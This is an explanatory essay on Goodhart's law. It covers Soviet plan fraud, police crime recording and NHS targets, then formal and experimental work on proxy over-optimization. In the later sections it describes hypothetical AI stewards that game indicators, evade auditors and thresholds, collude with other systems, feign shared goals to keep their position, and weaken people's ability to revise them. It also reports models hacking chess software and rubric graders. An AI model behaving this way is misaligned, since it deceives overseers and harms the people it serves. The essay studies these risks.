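The Soviet Union tried to run most of its economy by targets. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, set priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. Industrial quotas were usually set in rubles at fixed prices, and food quotas in tons. A factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20–50% of basic salary, and sometimes far more (Harrison 2010, *Forging Success*).

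Supplies often failed to arrive, and planners could raise a quota without warning, so managers kept reserves of materials, machines and workers. They had to hide these reserves from planners, who would have put any spare capacity to use. When the reserves ran out, managers could add fictional goods to their reports, a practice so common that Russians had a word for it, *pripiski*.

In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow that it had completed its August plan, but it didn't finish the work until 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44% of that month's plan to do, yet on 2 October it reported completing 100.3%. It finished the work on 15 October. The regional party knew, and helped by telling the director to catch up quietly. The scheme was probably exposed because the minister awarded the factory third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the prize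 was undeserved began to grumble.

Harrison studied Soviet archival records of fraud by managers, covering 59 trials from 1946–47 and 88 cases that party investigators confirmed between 1943 and 1962. Where the records gave a figure, the average fraud covered a shortfall of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. Earlier researchers, who relied largely on interviews with emigrants, had concluded that most false reports were small. Both findings could be right, because the archives contain only frauds that somebody noticed and thought worth pursuing. The archives therefore also can't show what share of all reported Soviet output was false.

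Managers seem to have kept the ratchet in mind even when they lied. In the 16 party cases that record the manager's claim, the median claim was 100.9% of the plan.

The best-known story about Soviet quotas is about a factory that had to produce a certain weight of nails and made one giant nail. It comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, not from factory records. In a real case from December 1960, officials in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof.

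### The Ryazan meat campaign

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted his country to catch up with the United States in meat production. He chose the farming region of Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, to lead the way. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) uses party archives to reconstruct what followed.

On 30 December 1958 the regional party pledged to deliver 75,000 tons of meat in 1959, up from 48,400 tons in 1958. Its leader, Aleksei Larionov, telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to double the pledge to 150,000 tons. Larionov agreed, and within a week the promise was on the front page of *Pravda*.

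By October 1959 the region had run out of cattle to deliver. Larionov set up a "meat commission" that seized animals from farms and households, and telephoned district leaders at night to demand hundreds of tons by morning. At one meeting he asked each leader, in front of the others, whether they would fulfil the plan. All said yes, and he didn't ask how. On 16 December Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons, and national newspapers celebrated.

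A later investigation found out where the meat had come from.

| Source of the reported meat | Tons |
|---|---|
| Ryazan's own production | about 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including from shops in Moscow | 39,500 |
| Cattle weighed for the 1959 plan but left on farms to fatten, some of them counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| Meat that shops resold to farms, which submitted it again using fake receipts | at least 16,800 |

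These figures add up to 147,500 tons, nearly all of the amount claimed. Buying meat elsewhere was legal, but it cost 237 million rubles and added nothing to the country's food supply.

Some people tried to expose the fraud. In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev to ask where the meat was. The district's leader called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced Evtiukhin as a drunkard and demanded his expulsion from the party. More than 60 local dignitaries signed a statement saying he was lying, and he backed down. When a state statistical inspector found irregularities in another district, Larionov had the inspector fired.

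Larionov had meanwhile pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. The campaign had used up hundreds of thousands of cattle and left the collective farms almost 350 million rubles in debt. Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960, the day before his expected dismissal. Nobody in Ryazan faced criminal charges, but investigations in other regions led to the largest purge of regional party leaders since Stalin's death. Khrushchev's colleagues held the affair against him when they removed him in 1964.

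Gorlizki argues that fear and ideology cannot fully explain the fraud, and compares Ryazan with Kirov, another farming region that supplied Moscow. Kirov had an equally domineering leader who also wanted to come first in meat production, yet officials there cheated much less. In Ryazan, Larionov had spent a decade promoting and protecting his district leaders, and they trusted each other enough to collude. Kirov's officials had weaker ties to one another. Two regions are too few to prove this, but the comparison suggests that loyalty within an institution can make gaming worse.

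### Crimes that the police did not record

Police officers write many of the records that politicians use to judge them. *Crime Recording* (2014), a report by HMIC, the official inspectorate of police in England and Wales, estimates from a sample that forces failed to record 19% of the crimes that people reported to them, or more than 800,000 crimes a year nationally. The rate was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences.

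The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record on the grounds that no crime had taken place. They judged 664 of those decisions wrong, including more than 200 that concerned rape. When officers did record a crime, they nearly always put it in the right category.

It is less clear how much of this was gaming. HMIC looked for firm evidence of dishonesty and found relatively little. It mainly blamed poor supervision and ignorance of the rules, though several forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past. James Patrick, a London police officer, told a parliamentary committee in 2013 that his force manipulated its figures. The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* reports that he said he was forced to resign. It also reports that the UK Statistics Authority later ruled that police figures no longer met its standard.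 The inspection's sample was large enough for a national estimate but too small to compare individual forces reliably.

The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York police officers about CompStat, a system introduced in 1994 in which police chiefs question local commanders about their crime figures. In their 2008 survey, more than 100 officers who had retired at the rank of captain or above said that pressure to show falling crime had led to unethical changes to reports. In 2012 they surveyed nearly 2,000 retired officers of all ranks, and many described colleagues who recorded serious offences as minor ones or discouraged victims from reporting.

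Officers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer the surveys, and their answers depend on memory. The surveys also cannot measure how many crimes disappeared from the records. The legal scholar Franklin Zimring compared police figures with insurance claims for stolen cars and the health department's count of homicides, and concluded that most of New York's fall in crime was real. Officers may therefore have exaggerated a real improvement.

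### Targets that may have saved lives

The English health service offers the best evidence on both sides. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each hospital and ambulance service, which depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers who did badly risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood called this "targets and terror".

Reported results improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In 1999–2000 some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but by 2003 even the worst reached nearly 70%. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had adopted star ratings.

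In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients in under four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been dealt with that quickly. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them in time, because the four hours started only when patients came in. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors were measuring performance. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real.

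Later research was more favourable. In 2008, Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such penalties, and found that the English regime had shortened waits for planned treatment. In a further study in 2010, they found little evidence that hospitals had neglected less closely watched work or discharged patients in worse health. These findings are consistent with the story of the eye patients, because 25 people can lose their sight without visibly affecting national averages.

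Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated what would have happened without the four-hour emergency target by assuming that the number of patients would have changed smoothly from one waiting time to the next, with no peak at four hours. They found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths by about 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, sometimes probably just to meet the target, but the researchers thought that faster treatment explained most of the lives saved.

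The estimate depends on how accurately the researchers reconstructed what would have happened without the target. Even so, deaths are a useful check on recorded waiting times, because altering a patient's arrival time does not help the patient survive. The peak at four hours was evidence of gaming, but it included some patients whom doctors had treated sooner than they otherwise would have.

### What made gaming better or worse

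The English emergency waiting-time target was close to its purpose. Waiting is unpleasant and, for some patients, dangerous, so most ways of shortening it help them. The tons of meat recorded on Ryazan's receipts were much further from the purpose of feeding people, and officials could produce receipts without producing meat. Recorded crime is further still from public safety, since a police force can lower the figure by ignoring victims.

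Independent audit also made a difference. Ryazan's superiors in Moscow had staked their reputations on its success and were slow to investigate. In England the government inspected hospitals constantly but had no regular system for checking the data behind the ratings. When auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Checking can bring quick results. HMIC says crime recording in Kent and Merseyside improved rapidly once police leaders there understood how bad it was.

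Severe penalties for missing a target can increase both effort and cheating. England's tougher regime probably explains why its waiting times fell faster than Scotland's, but it also gave managers more reason to alter records. Harrison cites a 2009 survey of companies that found a similar pattern. Accounting fraud affected 6.6% of companies that did not tie senior managers' pay to performance, and 15.5% of those that tied more than half of it. Companies that use performance pay may differ in other ways, so the link may not be causal.

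Penalties for lying varied widely. In the Soviet campaign of 1946–47, courts usually imposed prison terms, and they imposed the death penalty four times. At other times party investigators were lenient, and four out of five cases ended in a transfer or something milder. The penalties had no measurable relationship to the size of the fraud. A manager who falsely reported success could therefore expect a large, certain bonus and a small, unpredictable punishment.

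Some people do not game targets even when they could. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and stopped the operations before the government intervened. But professional honesty may not survive if honest managers lose their jobs while those who cheat get promoted. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, the idea that bad money drives out good. Close monitoring may not solve this, since Harrison describes experiments in which monitoring discouraged cheating but also weakened people's own inclination to be honest.

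### Which limits would hold for an AI steward

Several of these limits depend on human weaknesses. Gaming a target is hard work for people. Larionov's commission worked from early morning until nightfall, and it needed accountants, shopkeepers and farm chairmen to keep the false receipts consistent. An AI steward that managed the accounts of every farm and shop could do this alone. It could also try thousands of schemes in simulation and choose the one that auditors were least likely to notice.

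Human conspiracies also leak. Factory workers grumbled about an undeserved prize, and Evtiukhin wrote to Moscow even though his neighbours would not support him. Harrison infers from gaps in the trial and party records that medium-sized groups hid fraud best, because very large ones were more likely to include a traitor. A steward made up of one system, or of many copies with the same aims, might have no equivalent of Evtiukhin to report it. People could ask separately developed systems to check its work, but those systems might cover for it, as Soviet buyers covered for suppliers by signing for goods that had not arrived.

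Shame would be even less reliable. Publishing star ratings worked partly because managers hated seeing their hospital at the bottom of the list, and we have no reason to assume that an AI would mind. Its developers might train it to do as St George's did and report its own failures. That would be valuable if it worked, but people would then be trusting the figures because they believed the steward was honest, so they could not also use the figures as evidence of its honesty.

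Other limits on gaming do not depend on the weaknesses of whoever is meeting the target. A measure close to its purpose would leave less room for gaming. Independent people could count bodies, check whether flats have roofs, or ask patients how long they waited, as long as the steward did not control the answers. Random inspections would also help, because even a highly intelligent steward could not predict a fair lottery, although it might learn the result if it handled the inspectors' travel.

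Fixed thresholds would be less effective against a capable steward. The English family doctor Harold Shipman killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method that researchers tested on past records would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood point out that he would probably have kept his killings below the alarm threshold if he had known it. He seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion. A steward that knew how auditors searched for anomalies could stay below their thresholds far more precisely.

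The ratchet effect would not go away either, since it does not require laziness. Suppose a steward could raise life expectancy by five years at once, but expected to lose its position unless life expectancy rose by a year in each of the next five years. It would have a reason to release its medical discoveries slowly, and people would die while it waited.

Even a steward that never lied could do serious damage. Harrison argues that Larionov's fraud was not the worst possible outcome for Soviet consumers, because meeting more of the target honestly would have meant slaughtering more of the herd and having less meat later. Larionov did not slaughter more partly because it was easier to report meat that did not exist. A tireless and truthful system with the same orders might have slaughtered enough animals to deliver all 150,000 tons.

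## Why optimizing some measures can destroy what is not measured

As the Ryazan meat target suggests, a steward can do serious damage without lying, by optimizing hard for a measure that leaves something out. Researchers have worked out several ways this happens and some conditions that make it severe.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

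Regressional failure comes from luck. Suppose a steward tries 100 teaching methods in 100 schools and adopts the one with the best test results. The winning method is probably good, but its school probably also had an able group of pupils that year. If luck and teaching contribute equally to the variation in results, and both follow bell curves, the steward should expect a method that scored 20 points above average to score only 10 above average next time. No inexact measure can avoid this, though the winner is still likely to be better than most.

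Extremal failure happens when optimizing a measure pushes it outside the range in which people had observed it. In a country where people eat 1,800 calories a day, a rise in calories is a good sign of better nutrition. A steward that kept raising intake until they ate 4,500 would make them ill.

Causal failure occurs when acting on the measure does not affect the goal, or changes how the two are related. Children from homes full of books tend to do well at school, partly because educated parents both buy books and help with homework. A steward that delivered 300 books to every home would not make the parents any better educated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in training chatbots. Long answers are often better because they contain more information, so a chatbot rewarded for features of good answers may learn to write longer answers without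 adding information.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with different aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. An AI steward would be in the officials' position if it paid district managers by results, and in the breeders' position if people used results to decide whether to keep it.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about regressional failure. The second objection is fair, since Goodhart described a relationship that collapses, while luck only makes the winner look better than it is. But the categories are still useful in practice because they call for different remedies. People can allow for luck by discounting the best scores, and can find out whether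 books help by giving them to randomly chosen homes, but neither remedy would stop a capable opponent.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites a later experiment in which researchers told AI models to beat a chess program. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win.

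### Paying for one task out of several

The English hospital that delayed follow-up appointments to see new eye patients moved effort from an uncounted task to a counted one. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that an employer who expects this shift may do best to offer no reward for performance.

In their model, a worker divides attention between several tasks and receives

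pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured result

If a worker finds two tasks equally tiring and enjoys a certain amount of work, the worker will do that much for a fixed wage and will not mind how it is divided between the tasks. But if only one task is measured, even a small bonus for it makes an hour on that task worth more to the worker than an hour on the other, so the worker neglects the unmeasured task entirely.

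Suppose a nurse will happily work eight hours, and the value to her patients is

√(hours treating them × hours listening to them)

On a fixed wage, she spends four hours on treatment and four on the unmeasured task, and the value is √(4 × 4) = 4. If the hospital pays a bonus for treatments, she might spend ten hours on treatment and none on the other task. The value is then √(10 × 0) = 0, although she works two hours more. In this model, the best bonus is zero whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

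The result holds only when the tasks compete for attention. If preparing pupils for a reading test also makes it easier to teach them to think, a bonus for test scores can improve both. Employers can also split up the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone on a fixed wage. People could divide a steward's work in the same way, with one system rewarded for clean water and another running the schools without being scored, but the two systems would still compete for money, land and electricity.

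A fixed wage works in the model because the worker is willing to do some work without a reward and to divide it as the employer asks. People would not know whether an AI steward was willing to do the same.

### When resources are limited

An AI steward does not get tired, so it would be limited mainly by its resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people value, such as health or friendship. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent people from having as much as they want of everything. People give the AI a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

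"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if an AI keeps changing the world to raise a proxy score and the changes settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the proxy leaves out friendship and people still have a little of it. The AI could take some away, spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state was not final. This reasoning applies to any method of searching for a higher score and does not require the AI to dislike friendship.

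Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. The same arithmetic can describe a country with four attributes: health, income, friendship and political voice. Utility, meaning how well off people are overall, is the sum of the four. The resource constraint is

health² + income² + friendship² + voice² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each further point uses more resources than the last. Raising health from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of resources, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the country starts with 2 points each of health and income and 6 each of friendship and voice. The steward's score is health plus income. The table shows one path the steward could take.

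| Stage | Health and income (each) | Friendship and voice (each) | Steward's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Almost finished | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the steward does a lot of good. Even taking away a little friendship and voice benefits people, because the resources do more good when moved to health and income. Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5), its score keeps rising while people become worse off. The last stage is the most wasteful, since the score rises by about 0.1 and utility falls by almost 2. Anyone who looked only at health and income would see an improvement at every stage.

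If the score also included friendship, each of the three measured attributes would end at √(100 ÷ 3), or about 5.8, and voice would end at zero. Utility would be 17.3, which is above the starting level of 16 but below the 20 that was possible. Measuring more attributes therefore reduces the loss in this example, but it does not protect the attribute that is still unmeasured.

Whether people could tolerate that zero depends on which attribute is missing. They could do without public firework displays, and 17.3 would then be a fair description of their lives. A lack of breathable air would kill them and make their health and income worthless, but the sum would still be 17.3. If utility were the product of the four attributes instead, the country would start at 2 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 144 and end at 0. Political voice is a less obvious case, because people can live for years without it, but they lose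 a means of getting back anything else the steward takes.

Some attributes can also go far below zero. Having no say in government is bad, but slavery is much worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how bad the result can get, and it has two conditions:

1. Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set, which means that the set is bounded and includes its own edge.
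2. At least one unmeasured attribute can fall far enough.

If the first condition holds, a large enough fall in an unmeasured attribute could reduce people's utility to any given level or below, however terrible that level is. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails too, because an AI can then maximize at least one proxy while utility keeps returning to some acceptable level.

An example with two attributes shows why the lower limit matters. Suppose a steward has 10 units of resources, and utility is the sum of a measured attribute x and an unmeasured attribute y. A level x takes x² units and each point of y takes 1 unit, so pushing y below zero frees more resources for x. At x = 1 and y = 9, utility is 10. To reach x = 10, the steward must push y down to −90, which lowers utility to −80, and to reach x = 100, it must push y down to −9,990. If y could not go below zero, the steward would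 have to stop at about x = 3.2, where utility is also about 3.2.

The model leaves out ways one good thing can support another. Healthy people find it easier to see friends, and people with friends may stay healthier, so a steward that maximized health might protect some friendship, but only while friendship was among the ways of keeping people healthy that took the fewest resources.

### How large the errors can be

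A measure can also cover everything people value but be wrong by varying amounts. The effect of optimizing it then depends partly on how often very large errors occur. Statisticians call errors thin-tailed if huge ones are extremely rare, as on a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they are rare but not negligible. Sampling error in a large survey is usually thin-tailed. Mistakes such as misplaced decimal points, which can make a figure ten or a thousand times too large, are more likely to produce a heavy tail.

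Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as the true goal plus an error. They represent optimization by considering only cases in which the measure exceeds a threshold m, which they keep raising. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves centred on zero, then for high thresholds

average goal ≈ m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be high where the goal is low. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the average value of the goal rises by 0.8 for every point added to the threshold. As the threshold rises, the measure becomes less useful for identifying the best of the remaining cases, but the goal continues to improve on average, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign".

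They assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without this assumption, optimization can lower the goal even when the tails are thin. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the same formula shows the goal falling by a quarter of a point for every point added to the threshold. Such errors could arise if a steward's figures were most exaggerated in the districts it served worst.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example has a goal that averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, with errors that tend to be larger where the goal is lower. If the smallest possible error is 1, then for high thresholds

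average goal ≈ 1 ÷ m^(k − 1)

A higher k means a lighter tail. With k = 3 and a threshold of 100, the average goal is about 0.0001, because enormous errors produce nearly every score that high. Surprisingly, the lighter tail at k = 4 lowers the average to 0.000001. How the errors relate to the goal matters as well as their size.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied measures with heavy-tailed errors that are unrelated to the goal. In their example, the goal lies between 0 and 1. As the threshold on the measure rises, the average goal climbs close to its maximum and then falls back to 0.5, the same as for policies picked at random. Optimizing too hard in this example therefore loses the earlier gains but does no further harm. They also constructed a case in which the errors depend on the goal. There, the goal falls without limit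 as the threshold rises, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

These results suggest a rough guide to how selective people can be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.9, choosing from anything narrower than about the top half can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. An AI steward that compared a million policies and chose the one that scored highest on the measure would be selecting the top 0.0001%.

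A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how an algorithm can create large errors by changing the people it serves. A simulated user's tastes drifted towards whatever the algorithm recommended, but the measure of satisfaction underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539.

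Such reversals are common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect rewards in a wide range of small simulated worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That share depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often a steward would do harm.

### Whether a steward would maximize its indicators

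These results apply to optimizers, and a steward judged on indicators might not be one. Developers might train it by rewarding good figures, but Maier and colleagues argue that training almost never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective. The training software can represent only some possible systems, has limited data, and stops before finding the best one. A vision system trained on pictures of insects among leaves may learn to look for the leaves rather than the insects. A steward trained in places where good figures always came with praise from officials might learn to seek praise.

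Imperfect training may keep a steward from reaching the extreme states in the theorems, but it may also lead the steward to pursue something nobody chose. Maier and colleagues point out that nobody can write down exactly what people want or, therefore, work out the tails of the error in advance. They treat harmful over-optimization as the plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. This default is a judgement rather than a theorem, because the unknown tails may not be dangerous. The argument for a limit is that people could not find the point where optimization becomes harmful before passing it, and might then be unable to recover control.

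A steward that mainly wants to keep its position only needs figures that are good enough, which may be well below the maximum. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that when a search process produces a system with its own goals, that system has a reason to appear to share the search's goals. A steward that cared about people would use the indicators as evidence of how those people were doing, and would accept a lower score to protect things the score left out.

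Suppose people in the four-attribute country keep any steward that scores at least 10. A steward that wants to keep its position scores exactly 10 and spends the remaining resources on its own security.

| Steward | Health and income (each) | Friendship and voice (each) | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Wants to keep its position | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
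| Cares about people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The stewards that are best and worst for people have the same score, and the steward with the highest score falls between them in utility. Raising the required score to 14 would force the position-seeking steward to spend nearly everything on health and income, increasing utility under it from 10 to 14. But the caring steward would have to give up most of its people's friendship and voice to stay in office, reducing utility under it from 20 to 16.

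Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a compatible result for workers, that the best bonus is zero when a worker and an employer have the same objective. A caring steward could still be unsafe, because it could be wrong about what people value. If it maximized its own incomplete idea of a good life, the first theorem would apply to whatever that idea left out.

### Limiting side effects and revising the measures

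One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the AI leave unmeasured attributes unchanged. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), the steward could then raise health and income only to 3.7 each, and utility would reach 19.5. Because the other attributes stay fixed, any rise in the score is a real gain. But it is difficult to get an AI to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, and researchers who penalize side effects have found it hard even to choose a baseline for measuring them.

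The other remedy is to let people review the AI at regular intervals and either revise its measures or switch it off. This does not work against every AI, because one could destroy a great deal of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in its score before the first review. In that worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces unmeasured attributes only when this frees resources for measured ones.

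People should then measure the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility another point would add divided by the amount of the resource it would use. In the example, sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2 × the attribute's current level). At the start it is 0.25 for health and income and about 0.08 for friendship and voice, so health and income are the right things to measure. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point friendship and voice have the higher sensitivity, and keeping the original measures does harm.

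This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and revise the measures in time. Karwowski and colleagues propose a related method that stops optimization early and provably avoids the fall in true reward in their setting. In the four-attribute country, optimization should stop when the score reaches 10, but people could not tell this from the health and income figures alone.

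Combining both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies can lead all the way to the best state. At each review, people choose the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the steward maximizes utility from those two while leaving the others alone:

1. It balances health against friendship, reaching (5.5, 2, 5.5, 6) and a utility of about 19.0.
2. It balances income against voice, reaching (5.5, 4.5, 5.5, 4.5) and a utility of about 19.9.
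3. It evens out health and income, then friendship and voice, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20.

People would need to notice what they were running short of, including things that no statistic measured, and the steward would have to let them change its instructions. They would not need to work out a complete formula for a good life in advance. If the current measures left out political voice, a steward that maximized those measures would have a reason to reduce people's ability to change its instructions.

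## Whether many indicators together give protection

A steward that optimizes a measure tends to sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. An obvious response is to judge the steward on fifty indicators, or five hundred, and hope that the others make up for the flaws in any one of them.

### The case for averaging

Suppose each of n indicators equals how well people are really doing plus an error of typical size s. If the errors are independent, so that the size of one tells you nothing about the others, the average of the indicators has a typical error of

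s ÷ √n

If 25 indicators are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 2. More indicators also make deception harder. A steward with a 50% chance of faking any one indicator would have about a 0.1% chance of faking ten independent ones.

As with V-Dem's experts, shared errors defeat both arguments. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (rho), the n indicators are worth only

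n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the 25 indicators are worth about 4.3, and their average is typically wrong by 4.8 points instead of 2. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss in a panel of nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between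 this panel and nine independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, in which ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones and differences in model family and prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

A country's indicators can share errors because they rely on the same data. Life expectancy, school enrolment and the poverty rate all depend on population estimates, so one bad census distorts all three. An optimizer makes the problem worse because it selects for policies that every indicator overrates.

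Very large errors are even harder to average away. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors. If it also holds for averages, choosing safely from the top 1% of policies would take about 2,300 measures, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal and all with independent errors. If the errors had a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, no number of measures would make it safe to choose from a group smaller than about the top 15%.

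Averaging also does nothing for a value that every indicator omits, such as friendship or political voice in the country with four attributes.

### Training a chatbot on a checklist

Experiments with language models test many indicators at once on a small scale. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. When a question has no single right answer, the reward can come from a checklist called a rubric. A second model, the grader, ticks the criteria that an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria ticked.

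Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and science questions, using checklists with about 26 criteria each. They compared a weak grader with a strong one. To check both graders, they had three leading AI models from different companies apply the same checklists, but did not use their verdicts in training. At regular intervals they calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

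Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Having many criteria gave little protection because the graders made the same kinds of mistake across the criteria. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited points that an answer never stated, or accepted anything on the right topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

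A better grader could not fix flaws in the checklist itself. After the model was trained in medicine with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

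About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance explains the decline, since people can list what a good answer should include far more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. Anyone writing a national scorecard would have the same difficulty. However, the evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the checkers were AI models that may share mistakes.

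### Adding criteria up or making them hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation, based on how the grader's ticks become a reward. Researchers trained a small model on medical checklists with additive aggregation, a weighted sum in which a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. The model's checklist coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

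When the reward is a sum of criterion scores, an easy criterion counts as much as a hard one of equal weight. Suppose a checklist gives equal weight to recommending urgent care, mentioning fluids and mentioning a thermometer. The model always does the last two but recommends urgent care only 20% of the time. In a sum, each criterion is worth a third of the reward. Under conjunctive aggregation, an answer gets no reward unless it meets all three. Mentioning fluids is then worth only a fifth of the reward on average, because it helps only in answers that also recommend urgent care. Always recommending urgent care, rather than never, is worth the whole reward.

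The researchers therefore sorted each checklist into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria were met. They also tried adding failure clauses, each of which voids a group for a specific failure, such as delaying urgent care.

| How the model earned its reward | Checklist coverage | Physicians' held-out criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
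| Sum of separate criteria, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of the same criteria | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Groups with failure clauses recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points the model had lost. The score stayed well below the untrained model's, partly because the group scores were still added together, so padding an answer still raised the total. The comparison makes the untrained model look better than it was, since it scored well by giving cautious answers that left out most of what was on the checklists.

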